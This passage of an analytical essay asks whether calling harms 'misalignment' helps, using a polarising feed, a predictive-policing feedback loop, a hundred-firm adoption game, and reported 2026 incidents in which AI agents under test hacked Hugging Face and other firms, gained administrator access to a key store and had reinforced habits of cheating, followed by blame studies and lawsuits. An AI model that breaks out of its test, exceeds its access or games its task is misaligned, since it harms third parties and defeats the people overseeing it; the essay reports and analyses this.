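"Externality" fits the effect on citizens who never open the app, and suggests a charge or a limit on the company. It is a weaker fit for users whom the feed makes angrier, since they chose to use it. "Misalignment" can cover both groups. The feed works as designed, so someone who called it defective would need to show that a less divisive ranking was a reasonable alternative. The remedy would then be a redesign.

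*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* offers a way to judge a similar product without waiting for harm. It argues that developers of AI assistants that people use over weeks and months owe their users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. These are the duties of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who exercises discretion over another person's interests. A developer that lets engagement or retention figures shape how an assistant treats its users can have a conflict of loyalty even if no user suffers. The remedies are to eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop the activity. The duties are clear in advance, but they protect only users, and polarisation also affects everyone else.

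The remedy for the feed also depends on how it learns. If it learned people's tastes from old data, the polarisation is a side effect, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would call agnostic. If it keeps learning from live users, it may learn to make them angrier because angry people click more, which would be strategic. For the second kind of learning, the researchers propose training in a simulator so that people can check the system's behaviour before release. Both feeds could be equally misaligned in the wide sense, so the label alone would not show which needs the simulator.

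### A patrol model that learns from its own patrols

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers. Großmann uses it as an example of how an acceptable-looking action can set off harmful feedback. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the process with an urn that holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides where the only officer goes, and the ball returns to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. When it gains a ball, the chance that the new ball is red is

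(red balls × A's crime rate) ÷ (red balls × A's crime rate + black balls × B's crime rate).

The formula should depend on the crime rates, but its dependence on the numbers of balls causes a problem. The officer finds more crime in an area partly by going there more often, and the records don't show how much of the difference comes from extra visits. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random, with odds that depend on the starting numbers of balls, and the model never learns that the areas are alike. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, a split in proportion to crime would send about 48% of patrols to A, but the model ends up sending virtually all of them to B.

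Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug crime. The crime rates justified sending 56.7% of police to the district with more crime, but the model eventually sent all of them there, even though the simulated officers recorded crime accurately wherever they went. Adding crimes reported by residents weakened the effect but did not remove it.

The fix is to discard some of the records. If police visit A nine days in ten, the department drops nine in ten of the crimes officers find there and one in ten of those they find in B. With this filter, the simulated urns settled on the true proportions. The filter also kept PredPol, a commercial program, near the correct ratio in simulations, though the results were noisy, and it required no change inside the program. Ensign and colleagues caution that the fix might fail if records do not track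 true crime rates, and there is considerable evidence that they often don't.

Whether the patrol model is misaligned in the narrow sense depends on the target. PredPol predicts where police will record incidents, and a loop that sends police there makes those predictions come true. If the target is to distribute patrols in proportion to crime, the system fails. So people can identify this failure using the narrow sense once the police state their target.

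The wide sense covers the case too, but people who use it can still disagree about the cause. LaCroix counts predictive policing as misalignment, and stresses that arrest data are biased and that the communities most affected have the least power to correct the model. Giving those communities more power would be a sensible remedy for the second problem. But a department that only removed bias from its data would still have the feedback loop, since it arises even from accurate records.

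"Externality" draws attention to the people harmed, both the residents who get too many patrols and those who lose protection. It suggests compensating them, which would leave the patrols where they are. "Defect" leads most directly to the filter, because engineers would look for a fault. But they would have to test the software together with the patrols and the records, since the program on its own does what its designers built it to do.

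### One hundred obedient systems

Finally, imagine 100 firms that each decide whether to adopt an AI system. The system earns its owner 10 and costs each of the other 99 firms 0.15, perhaps by overloading a public office they all use. If *k* other firms adopt, a firm ends up with 10 − 0.15*k* if it adopts and −0.15*k* if it doesn't. Adopting therefore leaves it better off by 10, whatever the others do.

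| Firms that adopt | Each adopter ends at | Each firm that refrains ends at | All 100 firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.15 | −4.85 |
| 99 | −4.70 | −14.85 | −480.15 |
| 100 | −4.85 | – | −485 |

If all the firms adopt, each loses 99 × 0.15 = 14.85 to the others' systems and ends at 10 − 14.85 = −4.85. If only one firm refrains, it still loses 14.85 but earns nothing, so it ends at −14.85. All the firms therefore adopt, and all end up worse off than if none had. The early figures would look encouraging, because adopters make a profit as long as no more than 67 firms have adopted. But every adoption, including the first, reduces the firms' combined earnings by 4.85.

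Every system obeys its owner, so none is misaligned in the narrow sense. Großmann argues more generally that alignment "does not compose", meaning that it need not carry over from the parts to the whole. Retraining one system to consider the other firms would make it refrain. Its owner's payoff would fall from −4.85 to −14.85, the other firms would gain 0.15 each, and the owner would presumably undo the retraining. Retraining all 100 systems would work only as long as every owner passed up the extra 10 they could gain by undoing it.

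"Externality" is the most useful word here, because describing a cost as one means identifying who imposes it, who bears it and how large it is. A levy above 10 on each system makes adoption a loss, so no firm adopts, each ends at 0, and nobody pays the levy. A levy of 9 would fail, because all firms would still adopt and each would end at −13.85 unless the government returned the money.

If firms differ, the best levy is 14.85, the full cost that each system imposes on the others. A firm that stood to gain 20 would still adopt, for a combined gain of 5.15 across the firms. With a levy of only 11, a firm that stood to gain 12 would also adopt, for a combined loss of 2.85. The label "defect" is uninformative here because each system works as designed, so searching for something to repair would be wasted effort.

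The wide sense describes the outcome correctly and can quantify it. Without a levy, each firm would most like to be the only adopter, so two firms picked at random almost always have incompatible goals, and misalignment on Kierans and colleagues' measure is 0.99. With a levy of 11, every firm would most like nobody to adopt, and misalignment falls to zero. The measure can confirm that the levy works only after someone has proposed it.

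With suitable targets, the feed, the patrol model and the 100 firms all count as misaligned in the wide sense. Yet the feed needs a different objective, the patrol model needs a filter on its data, and the firms need a levy. The wide sense with a fixed target can therefore separate acceptable results from unacceptable ones, but it does not distinguish the causes of failure. People who use it still need a second term, such as "externality" or "feedback loop", before they can choose a remedy.

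Even "externality" can mislead if the analyst counts only some of the people affected. Suppose the systems hurt rival firms by forcing them to cut prices, so that customers gain everything the rivals lose. The firms' accounts would look the same, but each adoption would now leave firms and customers together 10 better off, and the levy would do harm.

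## Does calling a harm "misalignment" change who gets blamed?

To remedy these harms, the owner of the polarising feed would have to change the feed's objective, and a government would have to set the levy on the hundred firms. People tend to demand a remedy from whoever they blame, so it matters whether the word "misalignment" changes whom they blame.

How a harm is described can change who gets blamed for it. In 2020, only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians at Stanford Medical Center received doses in the priority round of COVID-19 vaccination, although residents were treating patients on the front line and some administrators and remote workers were on the priority list. The centre's leaders apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, recounts that protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks".

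People judge blame by considering whether someone could have acted differently, foresaw the result and meant to break a norm. A description of a harm includes only some of these facts. For example, "The algorithm left the residents out" gives a cause but omits the people who chose the algorithm or approved its list. Even if the description is true, it can lead people to direct their complaint to the wrong place.

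The same is true of the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Each description in the table suggests a different culprit.

| Description of the incident | Who seems to be at fault |
|---|---|
| The models attacked another company, which no human had told them to do | The models |
| Training had reinforced a habit of cheating | The developer |
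| The company ran the tests without its usual safeguards | The deployer |
| Most AI rules do not cover tests inside a company | The regulator |
| AI companies are in a race, and security slows them down | The race, which nobody runs |

The first three descriptions come from OpenAI's investigation, and the other two come from outside critics. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer because it was testing its own models. All five descriptions could be true at once.

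### Can there be a harm that nobody is responsible for?

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harms for which nobody is to blame, whatever those harms are called. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. People have control in this sense when they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives.

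The operating manual for an ordinary machine determines who has control of it. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because explosions are not part of normal use.

A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings. Errors are also unavoidable in a system that learns by trial and error. Nobody had enough control to be responsible, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic,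 or face the gap.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Earlier choices of that kind matter most in the Hugging Face incident. Even if nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the particular break-in, the company decided which safeguards to run, and researchers had documented AI systems cheating on their tasks a decade earlier.

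Other philosophers deny that there is any gap. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* disagrees with both pessimists who want a moratorium on AI and optimists who want to bridge the gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If responsibility traces back to a human, that person fills the gap. If it does not, and machines cannot suitably be blamed either, then it is a mistake to demand someone to blame. This second claim is more convincing for a lightning strike than for a product that somebody built and profits from.

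Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, agree that there are no responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless, and that the blame for the rest is indirect and belongs to designers, manufacturers or regulators. On their view, blame depends on whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable. Peter Königs takes the milder position that autonomous robots do create gaps, but that these need not be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody.

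Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates, if anything, too much responsibility. The argument concerns answerability, a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it harmed. Someone is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. In Kiener's example, a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be appalling to shrug and drive on, and the parents are entitled to an explanation.

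If an autonomous lorry hits someone, many people may meet both conditions, including the engineers, testers, compliance officers and whoever was using the lorry. Kiener thinks the practical difficulty is dealing with so many answerable people.

On this account, OpenAI would have to answer to Hugging Face even if its precautions had been flawless. Blame depends separately on whether its staff were careless. Neither judgment requires deciding how much of a mind the models have.

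### Many hands and agency laundering

Even when several people are responsible for a harm, outsiders may struggle to identify them. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. NEBHE, a higher-education body in New England, points out that when a harm builds up from many people's decisions, looking for one culprit can obscure serious faults and scapegoat whoever is singled out.

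The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and added three more barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, list them as treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and owning software without being liable for it. Calling a harm "misalignment" could create either of the first two barriers, because a developer might describe misalignment as a kind of bug, which all software has, or as something the machine did.

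Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a more deliberate wrong. People launder their agency when they obscure their responsibility for an action by handing it to a technology or process, and this keeps others from demanding that they account for bad results. The Stanford apology comes close to this, because "very complex algorithms" is the sort of explanation that discourages further questions.

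OpenAI's conduct fits the definition less well. It was testing the models, so it hadn't delegated a decision to them, and it later published a long account of its failings. Its critics mainly objected to how it described what happened.

### Does describing an AI as an agent let people off?

Joo ran three studies to test whether people blame an AI more if they see it as having a mind, and whether they then blame people and firms less.

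In Study 1, participants read about incidents based on real ones, such as a photo app labelling a user's Black friends as gorillas. They rated the AI's mental capacities, such as planning and feeling emotions, from 1 to 7. They then divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government.

The other studies varied how they described the AI. In Study 2, some participants read that the AI in charge of a vaccine list was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked Star Wars, while others read the story without these details. In Study 3, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. One version called it Tony and said it could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar.

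| Study | People | How they assigned blame | Blame on the AI | Blame on the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change to the description) | 180 | Shares adding up to 100% | 3.8 percentage points higher for each extra point of perceived mind | 3.0 percentage points lower |
| 2 (Tay) | 163 | Separate ratings from 1 to 7 | 0.66 points higher | No significant change |
| 3 (Tony) | 101 | Shares adding up to 100% | Higher by 0.35 standard deviations | Lower by 0.34 standard deviations |

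The AI received more blame in all three studies, but the company received less only when the shares had to add up to 100%. In that format, any extra blame for the AI has to come from someone else. Study 2 didn't have this constraint, so it is the better test of whether the description reduces blame on the company. If anything, the other parties' ratings rose slightly in that study. Joo notes that an earlier study also got different results from the two formats.

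The effects in Study 3 are also small and uncertain. Joo used one-sided tests, and neither effect would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. In every study, participants still blamed the company more than the AI.

In practice, blaming one party more may sometimes mean blaming another less, since a headline has room for about one culprit. *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found some support for this trade-off in one of its three studies, where blaming either the human or the machine more went with blaming the other less. But in all three studies, participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether that was the human or the machine. This suggests that readers who learn only about the model's misconduct will blame the model, and that readers who also learn of the company's lapses will blame the company too.

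Other experiments suggest that blame depends on duty and control. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) used a game about picking mushrooms and found that blame depended on who seemed obliged and able to prevent the mistake. According to *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024), people blame a human more if the human could in theory have taken control, even with no time to do so. Joo also cites studies in which people who saw a vehicle as more autonomous blamed its manufacturer or the government more for a crash. An AI that seems to act on its own can therefore increase the blame on whoever released it.

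Joo's participants read about an AI with a name and hobbies, which is very different from reading a technical report that calls a model misaligned. A direct test would give all participants the same description of an incident, change only whether it said "misaligned", "defective" or "misconfigured", and ask them to rate each party's blame separately. "Misaligned" could well increase blame on the developer, because people who think developers have a duty to align their models will take it to mean that the developer failed.

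### How OpenAI and its critics told the story

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, before it knew who was responsible, and said an autonomous AI agent system had driven it "end to end". Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were behind what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". It said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving a test and had gone to "extreme lengths" to do so. OpenAI also said it had deliberately left some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities.

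Critics thought the emphasis was wrong. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said that describing an AI agent as acting on its own drew some criticism away from the company, even though switching off safeguards is a human decision. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, the researcher Johannes Klingebiel summed up the message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model".

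Journalists and politicians introduced the word "rogue", which does not appear in OpenAI's July statement. The statement does not call the models "misaligned" either. The critics objected to an account in which the models did nearly everything, and OpenAI could have given that account without any technical vocabulary.

The legal scholar Kate Klonick developed the complaint most fully in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), written for the legal news site Lawfare. Klonick observes that OpenAI described models so capable that they fought their way out, rather than negligence or a badly built test environment. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," Klonick writes, but does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this pattern "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps promote its products.

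Klonick worries that the story leads to the wrong rules. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and one of them, Ted Lieu, warned that powerful AI systems "can go rogue". Klonick argues that a kill switch addresses the problem of a machine that is too powerful, whereas the incident involved a company that had disabled its own safeguards and had no outside supervision. Klonick would prefer independent audits of testing, mandatory incident reporting, and liability for harm to third parties.

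This is a plausible account of how a story could mislead lawmakers, but the bill is mixed evidence for it. The bill would also make large AI companies report safety incidents, which is on Klonick's own list. And although Lieu talked about rogue machines, the bill would impose its duties on the companies that make them, with fines of up to $20 million a day.

People do much the same with dogs. "The dog bit the postman" makes the dog the agent, but hardly anyone thinks the owner who left the gate open is innocent. The sentence misleads mainly when listeners don't know about the gate. OpenAI's July statement mentioned the missing safeguards, and critics relied on that admission, though people who saw only the headlines may have missed it.

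Some critics denied that the models had misbehaved at all. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that OpenAI was testing systems built to get round restrictions and hack into servers, so the models did what they were built to do and the real issue was OpenAI's "sloppiness". The disagreement is about what the models were meant to do. If they were meant to solve the test by any means, they did so, and the fault lies in where OpenAI let them do it. If they were also meant to stay within the test, they failed, and OpenAI can be criticised for its training as well as its containment. OpenAI is to blame on both readings, and perhaps more on the second.

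By late August, OpenAI had adopted the vocabulary of misalignment. Its second account calls the models' actions misaligned and has a section titled "An ecosystem of misalignment". Yet it also admits much more about the company:

- A team inside OpenAI had seen unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp its significance.
- OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.
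- With the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests could fall more than a hundredfold.

Some passages in the account still fit Klonick's reading, such as the description of "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI also maintains that it had tested the environment beforehand, which counts against the simplest version of the charge that it left the environment unsecured. But "misaligned" became prominent in the same document in which OpenAI accepted more of the responsibility, so here the word did not replace an admission of fault.

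The argument resumed when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay that described the agents as three successive "civilizations". In Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth warns that such language could distract from lax containment and testing. Patel replied that nobody could make sense of the agents' behaviour without words like "intention" and "collaboration". Both may be right, because words for goals can help predict what a system will do next, but deciding who should have stopped it requires facts about people.

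### Meta's contractor

Two weeks after OpenAI's first statement, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Its spokesperson, quoted in Financial Express' *How Meta's AI breached a real-world corporate network*, gave a very different explanation from OpenAI's, saying that "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an independent testing company, had inadvertently given the model access to the internet.

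Irregular's account was even less dramatic. It said the problem was the same one Anthropic, another AI developer, had disclosed the week before, and that there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" (Hindustan Times, *Meta's AI model 'hacked' another company's systems during testing*). Anthropic had reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had hacked three organisations (Fortune, 2026).

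News outlets assigned blame differently on the same day. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reported Meta's explanation that its evaluation partner had blundered. A CNN story published by ABC7 San Francisco as *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) added Meta to the companies "with AI agents going rogue".

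Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) accepted neither version as the whole explanation. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, she put "misconfiguration" in quotation marks and questioned Meta's own safeguards, its detection of unusual activity and how it authorised tests with weaker guardrails.

Meta's explanation makes the critics' advice look incomplete. It uses the mechanical term "misconfiguration" and doesn't treat the model as a person, but it still directs attention away from Meta and towards a contractor Meta chose. Replacing "the agent escaped" with "someone misconfigured the test" helps only if people also ask who hired that person, who checked the work and who approved the test.

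Meta can fairly say in its defence that Irregular deserves much of the blame if it was supposed to keep the model off the internet and failed, and that a company cannot inspect everything its suppliers do. But Kiener's test would still make Meta answerable if its choice to run the hacking exercise helped cause the harm, since a company that has its model attempt hacking must guard against real break-ins.

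### What the wide sense adds

OpenAI used "misalignment" in its narrow sense, and Meta's spokesperson shifted blame without using the word. Blame-shifting therefore doesn't require the wide sense, and critics who object to the wide sense because it shifts blame would have to show that it makes the problem worse.

When people blame a misaligned model for a harm, the blame can easily be traced to the model's developer. Tracing blame for a misaligned economy or industry may lead to thousands of people or to no one, because neither has a developer.

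The economist Christian Catalini objected to Patel's essay, telling people to stop treating the agents as persons and to "follow the money". Researchers at AI companies are in a race, he wrote, and anything that slows them down, including security, works against their strongest incentive. This is a wide-sense explanation in substance, although Catalini does not call it misalignment. If he is right, the explanation is valuable because it shows that dismissing a careless manager would achieve little, since the replacement would face the same pressure. Its danger is that OpenAI could also use the race as an excuse.

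Competitive pressure is a better excuse the less choice it left the company. OpenAI already had monitors and used them elsewhere, so extending them to these tests would hardly have made it lose the race. Similar incidents occurred at three developers, but Irregular says that those at Anthropic and Meta had the same cause in its test environment. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence of industry-wide pressure than three independent failures would be.

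Matthias's gap also poorly describes most harms that people call misalignment in the wide sense. The gap arises because nobody can predict a machine's behaviour. When each system does what its operator intends, as with the letters that overwhelm the planning office, each operator controls their own contribution but not the total. This is a problem of many hands, and it would exist even if the machines never learned anything. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) notes that people use "responsibility gap" for harms by collective agents as well as machines, and argues that the concept is defective and should be split in two.

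In the case of the hundred firms, the causes of the harm are easy to find, because each firm that adopts the system harms the rest. But no rule or shared custom requires a firm to refrain from adopting it, and under Kiener's two conditions, the firms are answerable for the harm only if they have an obligation to guard against it.

A government could create the obligation by setting the levy. A government that knows about the harm and can stop it, but does nothing, deserves considerable blame. The wide sense of "misalignment" can make this easier to see, because it shifts attention from the firms' individual choices to the rules they operate under. That benefit disappears if someone says "the economy is misaligned" without mentioning who sets the rules.

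## Who must answer in law for one system's acts and for aggregate harms?

Courts ask whether a company breached a legal duty, not whether its AI system was misaligned, before making the company pay for a harm or change how it operates. Existing duties cover most harm by a single system, although some cases are doubtful. They cover aggregate harms mainly where a legislature has written a rule for them.

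### What a claimant has to prove

People who sue over AI in the United States often rely on negligence and product liability. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports a discussion of both among legal and technology experts. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, and a legally recognised injury caused by that failure. A product liability claim requires showing that the system counts as a product and that it was defective or came with inadequate warnings.

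Neither test depends on whether the system did what its operator wanted. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a suit by a plaintiff known as K.G.M. over the design of Instagram and YouTube. Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The judge held that it does not protect design choices, such as beauty filters and features that maximise engagement. A jury then awarded damages and found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". As far as anyone knows, those features did what the companies wanted, so they were aligned in the narrow sense.

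A coding agent that builds the wrong kind of page has not followed its user's instructions, but the user has no negligence claim without an injury that the law recognises.

Lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot is a product. Hilbert notes that a federal court in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product in a case about a teenager's suicide. In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot be a product and that the company isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November, it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Claimants can prepare for either ruling. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads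 defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence, so part of the case could survive a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product.

Negligence also depends on what the company could have foreseen. In a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, the law professor Ryan Calo said negligence could be hard to prove when a model shows a harmful behaviour for the first time. Research on misalignment may therefore be useful evidence in court. A developer that has published findings about its models cheating on tests will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected them to cheat.

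### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a company sued in California cannot defend itself by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites this case and says that no defendant is known to have succeeded by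 blaming an AI system in this way. AB 316 bars an argument that was already failing, and its supporters mainly wanted to avoid years of litigation over new versions of it.

The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, worried that an earlier draft of the law might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

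Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian. Its maker can no longer avoid liability just by saying that the robot decided to swerve. But the maker can still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the swerve, or that the delivery firm had disabled a sensor. Much of what a company means by "it acted autonomously" can therefore return as an argument about foreseeability, but that argument is about what people at the company should have known.

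### The suits and investigations of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July has become an early test of these rules. Hugging Face indicated it would not take legal action, but a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST does not believe that any AI has hacked it, but claims a right to sue under California's unfair competition law. It wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without authorisation.

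LASST relies on AB 316 to rule out the argument that the agents, and not OpenAI, did the hacking. But Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the anti-hacking law LASST invokes covers someone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer system or causes others to access it. AB 316 doesn't remove the requirement of knowledge. OpenAI, which calls the suit "completely without merit", says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. LASST could reply that OpenAI knew from earlier incidents what its agents were likely to do, and the court would have to decide whether that is sufficient knowledge.

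California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on different grounds on 16 November. The suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, which under California law affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

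According to the state, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, though not all of these incidents were necessarily cyberattacks. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that in one case agents obtained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 for each violation.

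Bonta's case does not depend on the models being misaligned, and the same facts would support it even if OpenAI had never used the word. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which he dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth before safety.

Other authorities have also acted:

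- Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the Hugging Face incident. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims under consumer law, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. In late September, the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group.
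- The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) says the probe concerns unfair or deceptive acts. In October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).
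- Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation on 18 November into whether AI agents from OpenAI and other companies had entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026).
- At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to people who used ChatGPT, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes.

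These matters are all at an early stage, and no court had ruled on California's claims by mid-November. The criminal investigation may face the greatest difficulty, because many crimes require intent. Calo warns of "victims without perpetrators", a legal form of the responsibility gap. The civil claims require less, because a company can be negligent without intending harm, and a court can order it to change its practices without convicting anyone.

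### Hilbert's five layers of human choice

Hilbert, a social scientist at the University of California, Davis, argues that courts can assign responsibility by tracing human choices, without deciding what an AI system is or wants. Machine learning always starts from an objective that somebody chose, and people make more choices as they put the system into use. Hilbert sorts these choices into five layers. The table's last column applies these layers to the Hugging Face incident, using OpenAI's account of its tests.

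| Layer | What people choose | Who usually chooses | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What training rewards | Developer, investors | OpenAI set the objectives |
| 1. Training | Data, design and feedback | Developer | OpenAI's training reinforced a habit of cheating |
| 2. Deployment | Setting, users and safeguards | Deployer | OpenAI left some safeguards off |
| 3. Use | Instructions | User | OpenAI set the hacking exercise |
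| 4. Duty of care | Monitoring and correction | User, operator | OpenAI did not run its usual monitors |

For each layer, a court would ask whether the choice can be attributed to a particular person or company, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility follows. OpenAI filled every role in the incident, so there is little responsibility to divide. In a more typical case, one company supplies the model, another builds a chatbot on it, and a member of the public types the prompt.

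Each party's share of responsibility depends on how specific its intention was. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. Its maker decides which sides exist and how heavily to weight them, but doesn't pick the side that lands face up. If some rare rolls are dangerous, the maker should redesign the die or warn people about it. A user who ignores a clear warning, or works hard to produce the dangerous roll, takes on more of the responsibility.

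*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that human intentions carry over so neatly into an AI agent's goals. It describes those goals as generalisations from the agent's training data, rewards, prompts and surroundings, and argues that even in the best case no human will know or share them precisely. Hilbert can accept this, because liability requires only that the general type of harm was foreseeable. That reply works well for a break-in during a hacking test, but less well for a kind of harm that nobody has seen before.

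Hilbert also claims that the chain of human choices never breaks in current systems, and that it would break only if a system replaced its objective with goals that came from no human input. This is probably true. But because somebody always chose an objective, tracing the chain will always lead to a contributor, even where everyone took reasonable care. Whether that contributor did anything wrong still has to be decided under negligence or product law.

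Some of the legal support is also provisional. For example, the judge in the Character.AI case declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but only "at this stage". Hilbert discloses having given expert testimony in litigation over AI and social media algorithms.

A claimant outside the company may be unable to trace a harmful answer to one design decision, because doing so requires access to the model and the expertise to examine it. Hilbert therefore recommends presuming a defect when a system causes a foreseeable type of harm, and leaving the company to prove otherwise. The EU has adopted a more cautious version in its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that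 a defect is likely.

Assigning legal responsibility is even harder when a system has no owner. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law, under which a dog's owner was responsible for the dog but nobody was responsible for a fox. An open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified is rather like the fox, except that someone released it.

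### Why aggregate harms are harder

Hilbert's layers describe the contributions of many people to one system. When many systems each contribute a little to an aggregate harm, negligence law can fail at two points.

A claim can fail on causation. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Suppose a planning office that can read 200 objections a month receives 3,000. If any one resident had not written, the office would still have received 2,999 and the delay would have been much the same, so by this test no single letter caused the harm.

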